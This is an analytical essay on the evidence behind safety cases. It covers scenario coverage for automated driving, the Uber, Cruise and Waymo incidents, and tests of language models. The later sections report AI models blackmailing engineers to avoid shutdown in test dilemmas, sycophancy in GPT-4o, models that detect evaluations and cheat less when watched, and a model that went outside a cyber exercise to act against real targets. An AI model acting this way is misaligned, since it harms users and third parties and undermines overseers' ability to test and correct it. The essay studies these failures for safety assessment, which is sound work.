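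Hauer and colleagues give an example with invented figures, in which engineers have recorded 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. To rule out, at 99% confidence, a missing type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the engineers need 46,561 scenarios, so they have enough. For a missing type ten times as rare, they would need 512,982. The exposure formula gives nearly the same answers, because most of the time is spent waiting for the rarest type. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the experiments were also invented.

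The rule limits how common any one missing type can be, but not how common the missing types are together. A catalogue could satisfy the 1-in-10,000 limit and still lack 1,000 types that each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, and which together account for 1% of all scenarios. An assessor should therefore also ask for a Good-Turing estimate.

Both methods assume that the observations are independent and representative of later use. As Hauer and colleagues point out, more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

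### When a catalogue stops growing

Engineers can also plot the number of scenario types found against the number of scenarios recorded. If the curve flattens, they are finding few new types. Its slope is the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share, so if that share is 1.2%, the next 1,000 scenarios should add about 12 types. In the world with ten hazards, the curve would usually level off within about three million miles. With 100,000 hazards, about 90% of encounters would still involve a new hazard after a billion miles.

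A company's catalogue of scenarios can stop growing even though it is missing some kinds of situation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) separates two questions: whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the operational design domain, and whether the collected scenarios describe all the relevant details in the data. The catalogue could stop growing because test drivers keep using the same roads, which leaves gaps in the data, or because software puts every odd event into a familiar category, which leaves gaps in the scenarios.

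In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied Hauer and colleagues' method to drone footage of traffic on German highways. They used 9,841 three-second scenes to train a neural network to sort scenes into categories. They then calculated how many scenes they would need to be 95% confident of seeing every category, plus an undiscovered one that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenes.

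| Categories used | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this test, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed with 128. The traffic is the same in both cases, but dividing it more finely creates rarer categories, which take longer to appear.

The figures are approximate because the researchers ran far fewer simulations than the method calls for. They also balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common, so the frequencies don't match those of ordinary traffic. The network received only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it could not have formed a category for floods or low sun even if the drone had filmed them.

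### What counts as a new kind

The unseen share depends on how finely engineers divide driving into categories, from zero if all driving is one category to 100% if every moment is unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They extended the Good-Turing approach to include kinds that appear in the data but fewer than a chosen number of times. As they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 finer states, the share of use with too little data rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into states seen fewer than five times.

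That 95% doesn't mean that the device fails 95% of the time. A system that recognises walking on a carpet may also recognise walking on tiles, even if the engineers have counted them as different states. Situations should therefore share a category when a result for one is good evidence about the others, which depends on the system. A car that brakes equally well for red and blue lorries doesn't need separate categories for them, but a car whose camera can't pick out white lorries against a bright sky needs a category for that situation.

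Engineers seldom know this in advance. Roßberg and colleagues say that no reliable measure exists for choosing the number of categories. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said they continuously added scenarios to their collections, some from road data and some generated. But they reported no established way to tell when their scenarios were comprehensive or realistic enough. A safety case that gives a figure for the unseen share should therefore show how that figure changes with finer and coarser categories.

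### The heavy-tail argument and its critics

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that road hazards are so numerous because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Koopman's example, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". Training data may include many people, poles and stop signs without showing this difference.

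Koopman adds that the world keeps changing, so new combinations will keep appearing, and that retraining a car on a known problem doesn't always work. Koopman thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough of these cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if that is possible at all.

The argument shows that very many situations are possible, but not that very many of them are hazardous for a particular car. In the 2018 talk, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in a slide title, and the 100,000 surprises were an assumption. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how many kinds of failure have occurred once, twice and more often in their cars.

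The best reply to Koopman is that one repair can remove many hazards, as the argument from causes under ISO 21448 assumes. Suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and each group has a single underlying cause. The car then meets a hazard from any given group about once in ten million miles, so in ten million miles of testing it will meet hazards from about 63 of the 100 groups. If the engineers repair those groups' causes, they remove 63% of the risk instead of 0.1%.

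Learned systems might also handle new kinds of situation without repair. A car trained on many sorts of obstacle may stop for a carnival float it has never seen. In that case, a heavy tail of situations wouldn't produce a heavy tail of failures. But learned systems can generalise badly. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had not included rain or construction zones.

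Developers also try to fill gaps in the training data. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. This is a company's account of its own product, so it is weak evidence that the method works on hazards nobody has met. Koopman expects such data to help with some combinations but not to be enough.

Finally, a company doesn't have to find every hazard in the tail if their total risk is small enough. Koopman accepts that the aim was never to catch every case. If the 100,000 hazards together caused one mistake per billion miles instead of one per 100,000 miles, most of them could stay undiscovered without doing much harm. But to show that the total risk is this small, the company would again need billions of miles of driving or a good reason to expect the car to cope with unfamiliar situations.

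### The Tempe crash

When a robotaxi fails in a situation that people call rare, the situation may be rare only in the car's training or design. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system did.

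The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

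The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated such crossings when testing in a city.

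The crash involved an ordinary situation, a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing a city street in the dark. No one needed more test miles to discover that people cross there. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was an insufficiency of specification, because the designers had left that situation out. Since this kind of situation wasn't new, the crash neither supports the claim that hazards have a heavy tail nor refutes the claim that new kinds eventually run out. It does contradict any argument that relied on the design covering the ordinary situations on the route.

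Uber later changed the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Keeping those positions could also help with objects that nobody has listed, as long as the car can track them. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

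Koopman uses "edge case" for anything that a car's training data under-represents, however common it is on the road. This is useful for engineers because a car can fail in a common situation that its training left out. But Koopman also says that any mistake not caused by defective equipment is by definition an edge case. If so, the claim that edge cases never run out means little more than that cars will keep making mistakes. Tech Brew (2026), by contrast, reported that many robotaxi incidents, such as those around school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

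### Red-teaming and language models

It is still an open question whether new kinds of language-model failure run out under continued red-teaming. A developer could plot the number of kinds of successful attack against the hours a red team has worked. If the model stayed the same and the curve flattened, that would be evidence that the team had found most of what it could find with its current methods. It would be much weaker evidence about other attackers because, as *NOVA* explains, a Good-Turing estimate applies only to further samples from the same source.

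Comparing what two teams find can help estimate how many kinds of attack exist, including those both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 50 kinds. If 40 of them are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63. If only five are the same, the estimate is 500. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all kinds are equally easy to find. Teams that read the same research will tend to find the same attacks, so the true total may be higher than the estimate.

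Repairs make a flat curve harder to interpret. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox" in driving simulations, in which engineers correct a system until it passes a set of tests, but remove only the faults those tests can find. A model trained to refuse every prompt in a red team's collection may still answer a slightly different one. The developer should therefore start a new count after each update and include attackers who haven't seen the old prompts.

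There is a theoretical reason to expect a long tail of factual errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, that a model can't work out from other information. If the probabilities a model assigns to statements are well calibrated, it will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. Correcting one birthday doesn't help the model get others right. However, training the model to say when it doesn't know could prevent many such errors without anyone having to list the missing facts.

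## Does behaviour under test carry over to use?

A red team's results are evidence mainly about attackers who use similar methods. Most other evidence in a safety case also depends on the test resembling later use, including the exposure formula, tests of inability and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Fallback is the exception, because engineers design it for conditions that the tests left out.

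A safety case has to explain why the tested system and conditions are close enough to those in use. It also needs an expiry date and a description of the environment it applies to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to ask for both.

### Four ways a test can differ from use

| What differs | In driving | In language models |
|---|---|---|
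| Inputs | A new city has more rain than the old one | Users set tasks that the evaluators never wrote |
| Length or scale | Traffic signals fail across a whole district | A conversation runs to hundreds of messages, or several agents share a job |
| The system | The company installs new software after the test | The developer combines several changes in an update |
| Response to being tested | None, unless someone builds it in | The model recognises the test and behaves differently |

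More testing of the same kind doesn't remove any of these differences.

### New cities and new kinds of task

A difference in inputs is easiest to handle when engineers can measure it. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles in dry weather and ten per million in heavy rain. If 2% of its miles are in heavy rain, its overall rate is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 crashes per million miles

In a city where 15% of the miles are in heavy rain, the same car would have 2.35 crashes per million miles, or about twice as many. The company can work this out before it moves, because it has a crash rate for each kind of weather and can look up the rainfall. But if the new city has snow and the old one had none, the company has no crash rate for snow to use in the calculation. A simulator has the same weakness if it doesn't model how spray affects a sensor.

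Anthropic's Claude 4 models went through a comparable change, from chatting to working as agents. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour largely to its safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't prepare the models to act on their own.

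Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of "honeypots", scenarios like those in the test that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant didn't choose the unethical option. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

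Training on cases like the test led to good test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

Training material that looked much less like the test worked better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has no decision of its own to make. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of honeypot data, and it also did best in an older version of Anthropic's audit. The audit is also a test, so this is evidence that good behaviour carried over from one kind of test to another, which is weaker than evidence about real use.

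A model's test score can improve while losing its value as evidence in a safety case. If a developer trains the model on questions much like those in the test, a near-zero failure rate may mean little more than that the training worked on those questions. An assessor therefore needs to know what the developer trained the model on as well as how it scored.

### New software and old miles

A company that updates its cars' software often may never collect enough miles on any one version. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, and we assume it gets new software every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the version's fatality rate is below one per 8 million miles. The limit of one per 100 million miles is 12.5 times stricter.

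Miles from earlier versions add much only if the company is nearly certain that the update made nothing worse, as Zhao and colleagues' figures for new software showed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an update introduces a fault that kills someone every 10 million miles. On average, that possibility adds

0.05 × (1 / 10 million) = 1 death per 200 million miles

which is half the entire limit. Being 95% sure that an update is harmless is therefore not nearly enough. Engineers can raise that confidence by rerunning every simulated test on the new version, by keeping each update small, and by checking that it changes only what they meant to change. These checks are good at catching old faults that return. They are less good at catching a new fault in a situation that the simulated tests don't contain.

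### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers change language models in a similar way, and an updated model can pass its tests and still behave badly. OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

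OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy, just as a car may cope with glare or a stopped lorry but fail when the two occur together.

But OpenAI had also tested the combined model, and its standard tests generally found no problem with the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI followed the test results rather than the testers' impressions.

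The argument wrongly assumed that these tests would reveal a harmful change in how the model treated people. The A/B test used real users with their own questions, so unusual inputs can't be the whole explanation. The tests also lacked a measure of the harm. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had introduced as an extra reward in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please them would tend to do well on a test of whether they were pleased. A longer trial with the same measure might have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the harm.

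Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It planned to add a trial phase with volunteers in some cases.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Tests made of short exchanges can miss failures that take time to develop. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones. The model might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

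A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the answers do not get worse, because it contains more of them. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. A conversation with five answers then has about a 0.5% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a conversation with 200 answers has about an 18% chance. If the chance per answer rises to 1% after the first hundred, the figure for 200 answers becomes 67%. A developer who tested only the first five answers could calculate the effect of having more answers, but could not know about the rise.

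The assumption that failed here was that a safeguard that works at the start of a conversation will work throughout it. OpenAI responded by testing its models on a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The company also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

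Risk can also build up over several conversations that each look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests of this, along with short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next. Across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates alongside these figures. A safety case would need them, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

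### From one agent to a team

Developers usually test a model alone, but companies increasingly use several copies together, each with part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings.

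In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught on average about 16 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

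In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance the number of views against the amount of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17, so the gap doesn't consistently grow as models improve. A developer can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, and even a good result for a team on one task is weak evidence about how it will behave on another.

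Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the single agent's advantage to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the advantage in the sepsis task, but much less in the recommender task.

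Some sensible precautions, such as having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat, didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the single agent's level.

The tasks were artificial, with deliberately incompatible goals, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the size of the gap could be quite different in ordinary work. But the experiment undercuts any safety case that applies single-agent results to a team without further evidence. The developer should test the team with the roles and permissions it will have in use. If a customer later adds two agents or removes the safety lead, the developer hasn't tested the resulting system.

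### Models that recognise a test

The differences between test and use discussed so far are accidental. A language model can also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour for that reason, which would make the results misleading however carefully the evaluators chose their questions.

A road doesn't change because someone is observing it, and a car's software doesn't drive more carefully for an examiner unless somebody builds it to. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Investigators could look for the code and the engineers responsible. A language model can develop the ability to detect a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this. Models learn from text that includes published descriptions of tests. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial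 training predated Anthropic's article on the blackmail scenario, so that this training couldn't have included it.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but remarks about this appeared in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who search a model's answers for such remarks will therefore miss most cases in which it recognises a test.

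To find the rest, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

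In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task in which they were known to cheat, sometimes telling them in an opening line that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But a fall that large could make an unacceptable system appear acceptable.

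The effect on a test result is easy to calculate if evaluators know how often the model recognises a test:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate otherwise

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and cheats at the two rates that peralice found. The measured rate is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%. If the model mistakes a tenth of its real tasks for tests, its rate in use is about 31%. Running a hundred times as many tests would give a very precise estimate of 12%. (The 80% comes from a different model, so this is only an illustration.)

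Evaluators could correct for the difference if they knew both rates. They could estimate these rates by interfering with the model's internal signals of recognition and observing how its behaviour changes. Anthropic reported experiments of this kind on Mythos Preview in April 2026. The method depends on finding the right signals, and suppressing them may disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

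### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The opposite mistake is also possible. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the exercise and, in nine of the 43 runs, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

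*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

The incident showed that a model can be wrong about what is at stake, so developers can't excuse bad behaviour in a test just by saying, as they sometimes have, that the model knew nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule is right for a safety case because a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are simulated is safe only if that belief is reliable.

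The incidents in cybersecurity tests also changed Anthropic's own risk assessment. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### Tests built from real use

The most promising way to address all these problems is to base tests on what people do with the system. Realistic tests have inputs closer to those in use and should also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. For this reason, UK AISI worked to make its tests realistic when it examined whether Claude models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research.

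Random samples of real use seldom include enough dangerous cases to test a safeguard. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a sample of 10,000 messages would include only about five. OpenAI therefore also builds tests from especially difficult cases, and warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 allows a rough check on whether results from such tests carry over to use. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions, and OpenAI also estimated the improvement in real conversations. The table converts the published test scores into failure rates.

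| Area | Failures in difficult tests | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The improvement carried over to real use in all three areas, but in two of them it was smaller than in the tests. For emergencies such as psychosis, OpenAI's estimates suggest that about one failure in nine remained in the tests and about one in three in real conversations. OpenAI used the same definitions of a good answer for both estimates, so a mistake in those definitions would affect both.

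Recorded conversations are also a weaker test when the model changes, because the users in them were replying to the old model. If a developer replays the first 99 messages of an old conversation and asks the new model for the hundredth, the test ignores that the new model might have steered the conversation somewhere safer or worse. Engineers have the same difficulty when they replay recorded traffic through new driving software, because the other drivers were reacting to the old car. A simulated user or driver can react to the new system, but then the test again depends on how realistic the simulation is. A small trial with real users avoids both problems, but it exposes them to whatever the tests have missed and can't show how use will change later.

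## Do fallbacks hold in the events they were meant for?

A real emergency is the fairest test of a fallback. The argument for relying on one depends on three premises, that the system detects its problem, that the fallback is safe at that place and time, and that help is available when needed. Two incidents in San Francisco tested these premises. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback. In December 2025, a power cut left Waymo cars standing at junctions, waiting for answers from remote staff.

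### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

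The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The times in the table start from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
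| 0 s | It hits her at about 19 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | The software notices that the wheels are turning unevenly and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, although it calculated that a car braking the moment she landed would have stopped in time. It judged the dragging differently, concluding that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

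### How the car chose the wrong fallback

After a collision, the car could fall back on staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed.

The software located the impact using its tracking from just before the collision. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its set response to a side impact of that severity was to pull over.

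The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the location and drove on. Exponent's account suggests that the car would have stayed still if either the tracking or the map had been right. As with the stopped lorry in low sun, two weaknesses together caused the harm. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

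The fallback argument fails here because it assumes the fallback is safe, and the pull-over caused the dragging. The car detected a collision, and its software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so it needed to locate her but not to recognise her as a pedestrian. A car can stop for an unidentified obstacle with little information about the scene, but to move after a collision it has to detect what is around and underneath it. The pull-over therefore needed its own safety argument, covering untested situations just as the argument for ordinary driving does.

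Remote help also came too late. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off, and was already pulling over when remote staff connected to it within five seconds. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it not move at all until it has established the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. This second rule shows how an argument from causes can cover untested situations. It protects a person under the car however they got there, so nobody needs to have foreseen that another car, such as the Nissan, could throw them.

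### How rare the situation was

According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a crash. But Cruise told the US road-safety regulator that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 recalled systems were in cars that each drove 100 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would have one such collision every 3.5 months to 2.9 years.

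Cruise had driven just over five million miles, and this was the first time one of its cars had been involved in injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the chance of encountering the problem at least once in five million miles is about 5% to 39%. Driving that far without encountering it would therefore have been weak evidence that the post-collision fallback was safe.

### The failure to disclose the dragging

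The day after the crash, Cruise staff met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but they didn't mention it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to mislead them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

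Cruise's failure to disclose fully weakens any argument that relied on the company to learn from incidents and report them openly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. The failure does not affect the fallback argument, because full disclosure would not have made the pull-over any safer.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

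Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

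Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. That figure includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many were waiting for an agent. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) documents the harm to emergency services in more detail. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another stopped car at the substation where the outage started. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from the power cut's, so it's unclear how much of the city's congestion Waymo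 caused.

In this incident, the cars recognised the dark signals, so the premise about detection held, but the premise about help did not. Waiting at a junction was a reasonable fallback for one car that would get an answer in seconds, but it became unsafe when many cars waited for minutes on streets that ambulances needed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

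### When one event affects every car

A common-cause failure happens when a single event causes several failures that a safety argument treats as independent. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time. If they need it independently, about ten will need help at any moment, and 20 agents will be enough about 99.8% of the time. If one event makes every car need help at once, 980 have to wait. At one minute per request, the agents finish the last request after 50 minutes.

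The event that stops the cars can also weaken the help they depend on. The San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling cars back to its depot at about 3 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. The city's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, so they had less time to deal with stopped cars.

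Waymo said that its confirmation protocol had been effective in smaller outages. That may well be true, but it was poor evidence about a large one, because queues for help can grow abruptly. Suppose agents can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 66 arrive, the queue grows by six a minute, so after 50 minutes it holds 300 cars and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. A protocol that seems to work perfectly can therefore cause a traffic jam when requests rise by about a third. To find out how many requests the protocol can handle, a company has to test it under a heavier load than it has yet experienced.

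It's harder to explain why Waymo reached that point. Even if all 7,000 crossings happened between the start of the outage and the suspension of service, they averaged only about 24 a minute. If 70 agents were on duty, as in February 2026, they would have had nearly three minutes for each crossing, even if every car had sent a request at every signal. But the agents also served other cities, and Waymo says the requests came in a concentrated spike.

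The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests another possible explanation. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would. Outsiders would need to know when requests were made and answered to decide between these explanations. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stopped cars as a trade secret. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

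### Which safety case would have included the blackout

A safety case based on long use would probably have missed this scenario. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but those miles may include very few blackouts of this size. The 829 cars don't provide 829 independent observations either, because they were all in the same blackout. And if the record counts only crashes and injuries on the road, it leaves out a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance.

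An analysis of causes under ISO 21448 would surely have included dark signals, and engineers would have checked that a car stops, asks a remote agent if necessary and then proceeds. To find the problem, they would also have had to include "no answer from the remote agent" as a triggering condition and consider its effect on hundreds of cars. A scenario catalogue could have included a dark junction without revealing the jam, because a scenario usually has only one automated car. Adding two parameters, the number of the company's own cars nearby and the time each waits for an answer, would have been enough to reveal the jam in simulation.

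On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, SFMTA says. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A safety performance indicator for the hotline's response time would have crossed any sensible threshold that day, giving a warning six months before the blackout.

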